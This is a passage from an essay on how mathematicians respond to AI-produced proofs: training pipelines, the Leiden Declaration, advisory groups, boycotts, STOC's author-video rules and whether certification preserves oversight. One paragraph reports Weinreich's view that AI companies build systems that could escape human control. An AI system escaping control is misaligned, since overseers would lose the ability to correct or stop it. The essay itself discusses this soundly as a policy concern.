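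It will also have to pay them. One respondent asked whether a university would rather spend $40,000 a year on a postdoc or $2,000 on AI for a professor. Advisers are similarly tempted to use AI in place of students. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* (2026) describes scientists who use AI as "proxy graduate students" because it answers in minutes instead of a week. The professor gets help sooner, but no student learns from providing it. Some students in the survey said that when they took a question to their adviser, the adviser told them to ask AI.

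Even advisers who want to train students may hesitate to take them on. Koberda recounts that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, stopped taking graduate students because he worried that a conventional project might prepare them for a career that would no longer exist. At a press conference that month, Tsimerman also urged young people to keep learning and to engage with AI, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. The two positions are consistent, but if most advisers stopped taking students, few people would learn to judge research-level mathematics.

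The resulting shortage would take years to appear. Suppose a field has 300 experts who each train for 10 years and then work for 30, so that 10 retire and 10 replace them every year. If the field then admits no students for a decade, the number of experts stays at 300 during that time because earlier students are still finishing. It falls to 200 over the next 10 years, even if admissions have returned to normal by then. Koberda thinks it would be reckless to dismantle mathematics departments on the assumption that people could easily rebuild the same culture later. The example supports his view, since a university that waited for a visible shortage before acting would be at least 10 years late.

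## Rules and campaigns to keep people in charge

In 2026, before any shortage of experts had appeared, some mathematicians wrote a declaration, conference rules and hiring advice meant to reserve certain tasks for people, and some called for a boycott. These are attempts to make the human role permanent by choice. They protect different tasks, and some would make more sense than others if AI never made a mathematical mistake.

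### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians met in Leiden to discuss the mechanization of mathematics. A working group of 16 spent the next eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The declaration names five values the group wants to preserve.

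1. Proofs give the highest degree of certainty and show why a result is true.
2. Each result has authors who take credit for it and answer for its correctness.
3. Others can check an argument, in principle without proprietary knowledge or equipment.
4. Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance.
5. Mathematicians build up understanding and judgement, and decide for themselves what to study and how.

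The group sees a threat to each value, but only the first is mainly about wrong proofs. The others are that models reuse ideas without crediting anyone, employers reward AI use for its own sake, companies announce results by press release, and researchers choose questions because machines can answer them. The declaration's main requests cover a similar range of concerns.

| Request | Task it protects | If AI never made a mathematical mistake |
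|---|---|---|
| Human authors alone are responsible for correctness and citations | Answering for acceptance | Less to answer for, though someone must still credit earlier work |
| Authors disclose the tools they used | Checking | Less useful for finding errors, still useful for giving credit |
| Organizations set standards for AI results, such as a human description of the central argument or a formal proof | Understanding and checking | The description would still matter, but the formal proof would add little |
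| Results appear in peer-reviewed venues | Checking, and judging what matters | Still useful for judging what matters |
| Funders support public laboratories independent of industry | Choosing the question | Unchanged |

The first request is weaker than it looks, because Levent Alpöge could accept responsibility for his proof of the Riemann hypothesis without having mastered large parts of it. A requirement to provide a human description of the central argument would have been harder for him to meet, and he didn't have one on 20 November. But the group only suggests such a description as a standard that organizations might adopt, and nothing in the declaration is binding.

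Alper and colleagues ask mathematicians to consider whether preserving these values is worth getting some results later. An engineer waiting for a theorem might answer differently from a number theorist who hopes to prove it.

### Advice, and a call to stop cooperating

After OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in September, 25 Fields Medal winners signed a declaration of "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field, Howlett reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead set up the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent group of nine.

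The group AGMAI offers advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics, and it publishes its recommendations. Its members are unpaid and have no power over a company's decisions. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality requirements.

The advisory group's first job was to advise OpenAI on releasing a large number of results. OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September, that its model had already solved more than 100 long-standing problems. The group published its advice on 29 September. According to a summary by Capucci (2026), the group first invited the companies not to do this kind of work, and later said they would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equal access to their best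 models. A week later, OpenAI released its 722 papers.

The advice mainly protects the choice of questions, and it doesn't depend on AI making mistakes. A doctoral student who has spent two years on a problem loses it at least as surely to a correct proof as to a flawed one. Equal access would also let thousands of mathematicians ask the models their own questions, whereas OpenAI's staff had chosen about 4,000 questions for them. But the group could influence only how OpenAI published, because the company alone decided whether to publish.

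The day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. More than 100 mathematicians had founded the association a month earlier. In AHM's *Statements* (2026), its communications group calls the release of over 700 files "a demonstration of power" and rejects OpenAI's view that it advances mathematics.

The best argument for a boycott is that advice had just failed. A company can ignore advice without consequences, but it can't easily replace the mathematicians who work for it, explain its results and tell the public that those results matter. If enough of them refused, OpenAI would have a reason to listen. This argument would still hold if all 722 papers were correct, because the association objects to who made the decision and how.

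A boycott would also have drawbacks. About 58% of the October results had no complete Lean certificate, and these are the results for which OpenAI most needs outside experts and other mathematicians most need someone to check the work. If "work with OpenAI" included reading its papers, a boycott would leave errors in place for anyone who relied on those papers. As OpenAI formalizes more of its results, it will need fewer outside checkers, and the threat of a boycott will put less pressure on it. The boycott would also apply only to OpenAI, and a different company produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis six weeks later.

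### The case for total opposition

Max Weinreich, who studies algebraic dynamics, would go much further. In the published version of his essay *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) argues that mathematicians do not need to use AI and should not. The association grew out of the roughly 150 emails he received after circulating the first draft in August.

Weinreich argues that mathematicians care more about practising mathematics than about possessing solutions. They invite colleagues to speak about their latest results, important or not, and they value hard problems partly for the research these inspire. In his view, a paper mainly certifies that its author practised mathematics and fully understood something. A machine's paper does not certify this, even if every line is correct.

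Weinreich also thinks that nobody can get the same understanding by reading. He asks mathematicians whether they best understand the papers they have refereed or the ones they have written up themselves. Most would probably choose the ones they wrote up, as he expects. But a person can write up a proof that a machine found, as Philip Engel did for the six-dimensional sphere, so the comparison supports having people write up proofs but not banning AI from finding them. Weinreich would reply that people also learn by finding the solution. That is true, but they can still do that with problems a machine has already solved.

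Weinreich doubts that explaining AI's proofs would give people a worthwhile role instead. When Terence Tao published an explanation of the Jacobian counterexample, he disclosed that it reported ideas he had got from AI. Weinreich compares this future to an old chess trick in which a novice plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure of either one win and one loss or two draws, but has only relayed the grandmasters' moves.

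He also makes a separate ethical argument. He believes that AI companies are building systems that could escape human control, and that they use mathematics to advertise these systems because theorems impress the public and cost nothing to give away. Mathematicians who help would then share the blame for any disaster. More reliable mathematics wouldn't answer this argument, because a system that never made a mistake in a proof could still be dangerous in other ways.

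Weinreich also questions whether existing checks are independent. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google funded First Proof, and that some of the money went towards research grants for its referees. Blind grading in the second round limited favouritism between systems, but it did less to stop referees from wanting to please the companies in general.

Lazić (2026) refuses to use AI anywhere because he thinks giving up any skill "diminishes what it means to be human". Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip* reports that Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at Caltech, wants a moratorium on asking language models to prove new theorems. She has also proposed separate journals for machine mathematics, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*.

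Weinreich's proposals are milder than his title suggests. He wants each department to have a committee on AI, reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid it, and give AI-free papers more weight in promotion. He thinks these measures could keep human mathematicians going, at least as a minority. He criticizes both optimists and pessimists for assuming that everyone will have to use AI, because a community that hires its own members can change what it rewards. He is right that mathematicians have this power, since universities largely let each research community judge the value of its members' work, as Boaz Barak notes in *Math after AI*.

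### Can mathematicians refuse AI's results?

Barak wrote *Math after AI* partly in reply to Weinreich. He argues that academic mathematics can't survive by rejecting AI's discoveries, because applications are important. They deeply interested Archimedes, Newton, Euler, Gauss and von Neumann. He also asks whether an "AI-free" paper could cite a result that AI had helped to prove.

Suppose a number theorist works entirely by hand and proves that a certain formula holds if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Before November she had to state that condition in her theorem. If an AI-free paper can't cite the new proof, she has to keep the condition even though she knows it holds. If the paper can cite it, her theorem depends on an argument that machines wrote and checked. Weinreich could avoid the problem by defining "AI-free" in terms of how an author worked, not what the author cited. A department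 could then prefer her to a candidate who had prompted a model.

So Barak's reply is a good argument against refusing to use AI's results, but it doesn't show that mathematicians have to use AI in their own research. An engineer can use a theorem proved by a machine while a university pays people to prove theorems without AI. Barak's stronger objection is about funding. He notes that scientists have lived off royal patrons, private wealth and day jobs, and that states have paid for pure research only since the seventeenth century. A department that ignored what engineers needed might lose state funding and have to find patrons again.

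Supporters of AI also want people to direct mathematics. In October the Harvard Center for Mathematical Sciences and Applications brought together 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry. Its *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends lasting partnerships with AI companies, guided by mathematicians, and treats formal proof as a supplement to existing practice. The best argument for this approach is that if mathematicians refuse to take part, the companies will choose the questions alone. It is uncertain whether mathematicians would guide such partnerships, since AGMAI had offered guidance a few weeks earlier and OpenAI had gone ahead.

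Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences also favours using AI under human direction. Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, quotes the Academy's view that identifying promising questions, providing key ideas, assessing AI's reliability and developing understanding "will remain essential" human work. Better machines could take over most of these tasks, but people would still have to develop their own understanding.

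On 29 October, the Royal Society held a meeting on the same issues, with more than 300 people in London and over 750 online. Ben Green of Oxford, who organized it with Jonathan Keating, opened by describing "the potential for a golden age" in which much of what mathematicians value is under threat, according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*. The Society's summary covers discovery, verification, human understanding, publishing and early careers, but it reports a range of opinions and sets no rules. In Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), Richard DeMillo welcomes the meeting as a sign that institutions see a threat to the discussion and scrutiny that mathematicians depend on. His view is reasonable, but a meeting alone does not protect any of the five tasks.

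### Asking authors to show that they understand

The committee of STOC, one of the main conferences where theoretical computer scientists publish, adopted experimental rules for 2027.

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- All authors must be human, and they are responsible for the paper. Submissions are public and carry their names.
- Within two weeks of the deadline, an author must submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work.
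- Authors may use AI if they disclose any substantial use. Reviewers may use it with the authors' consent, but remain responsible for their reviews.

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives three reasons for the rules: too many papers, too many mediocre ones, and speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own work. None of these concerns errors in AI proofs, so the rules would still make sense even if AI proofs were always correct. The cap protects reviewers' time, the named authors answer for their papers, and the video is meant to protect understanding.

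Submissions to STOC rose despite the cap of five papers per author. STOC lists 1,665 for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years and above the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee thought likely. There might have been more without the cap, but five is a generous limit when most people submit one or two papers.

The video requirement is stricter, at least as written. An author must appear in the video and give the talk, although AI may help with the slides and organization. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. Watching all 1,665 videos once would take roughly 690 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members.

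A recording doesn't show whether the speaker can answer questions, though, which was the committee's original worry. Someone who had only carried messages between two AI systems could rehearse a good 25-minute script, but would find it harder to explain, live and without help, what goes wrong if a condition is dropped. Asking such questions for ten minutes per paper would take each committee member less than three hours, not counting arranging the calls. The committee calls its rules experiments, so it may try this later. FOCS, the other leading conference in the field, is still consulting its community about rules for 2027.

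Hiring committees face the same problem. According to Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), a group of theory faculty want committees to consider any of a candidate's work from before July 2026 but at most three works from then on, and to test how well the candidate understands them. Several European funders already limit how many papers they consider. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, says that applicants under such a system care only about their three best papers.

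A limit of three removes the reward for quantity, but not the advantage of having more papers to choose from. If each paper has a 5% chance of being outstanding, someone who writes three has a 14% chance of having at least one outstanding paper to submit, while someone who produces 40 with AI has an 87% chance. The test of understanding therefore matters more than the limit, and it would matter just as much if all 40 papers were correct. Etingof and Gerovitch would rely on talks, discussion and oral examination for the same reason. They would also respect colleagues who choose to be "AI-vegan".

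Weinreich proposes a more radical version in case AI use becomes normal. Journals would replace authorship with co-ownership. Any mathematician who could show an author's level of understanding would become a co-owner of the paper, even years after publication, so some papers might have hundreds of co-owners. He admits this would take an immense amount of time, since explaining one paper fully to a sceptical audience can fill a graduate course. A department that ran ten such courses a year would need 72 years to cover the papers in OpenAI's October release. Most of those papers would have no co-owners, so readers would at least know that nobody had shown they understood them.

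### Oversight or a profession?

These rules certify that a person understands some mathematics, but they preserve oversight only if that person's judgement can change what happens to that mathematics.

STOC's reviewers can change only a little. They decide who speaks in Atlanta next June, but the papers are already public, and anyone can build on a theorem that the committee rejects. OpenAI didn't need a journal's permission to publish 722 papers. Mathematicians control jobs, talks and prizes, so their rules mostly affect people who want those things, and to that extent the rules protect the profession.

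They could still help oversight indirectly, by maintaining the supply of experts who can question a machine's work. That depends on testing the right ability, because an author who can summarize a proof fluently may still be unable to find its weak point.

Even then, certification isn't enough, because nobody has to consult a certified mathematician before using an AI-generated theorem in a bridge or a banking system. A pilot's licence, by contrast, protects passengers because the law requires a licensed pilot in the cockpit. A rule about understanding would provide oversight only if someone gave the certified person a decision to make, such as whether a safety agency may rely on the theorem.

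In *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician Vincent Runge (2026) imagines a future in which mathematicians keep their profession but do much less oversight. People would write papers mainly to help one another understand mathematics, while a "Mathematical Universal Machine" measured the subject's progress. Every mathematician in that world could pass STOC's video test, but unless they could also dispute and change the machine's measurements, they would have no say over which mathematics counted as progress.

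Some people would want to keep the profession anyway. According to Boston Review, Pierre Deligne, who won the Abel Prize, chose mathematics when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing". That is a good reason to want the job, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to pay for it. Weinreich himself asks how mathematicians could persuade politicians to fund them if research no longer required them. Besides showing that they understand their own papers, they would have to convince the public that it benefits from having people who understand mathematics.
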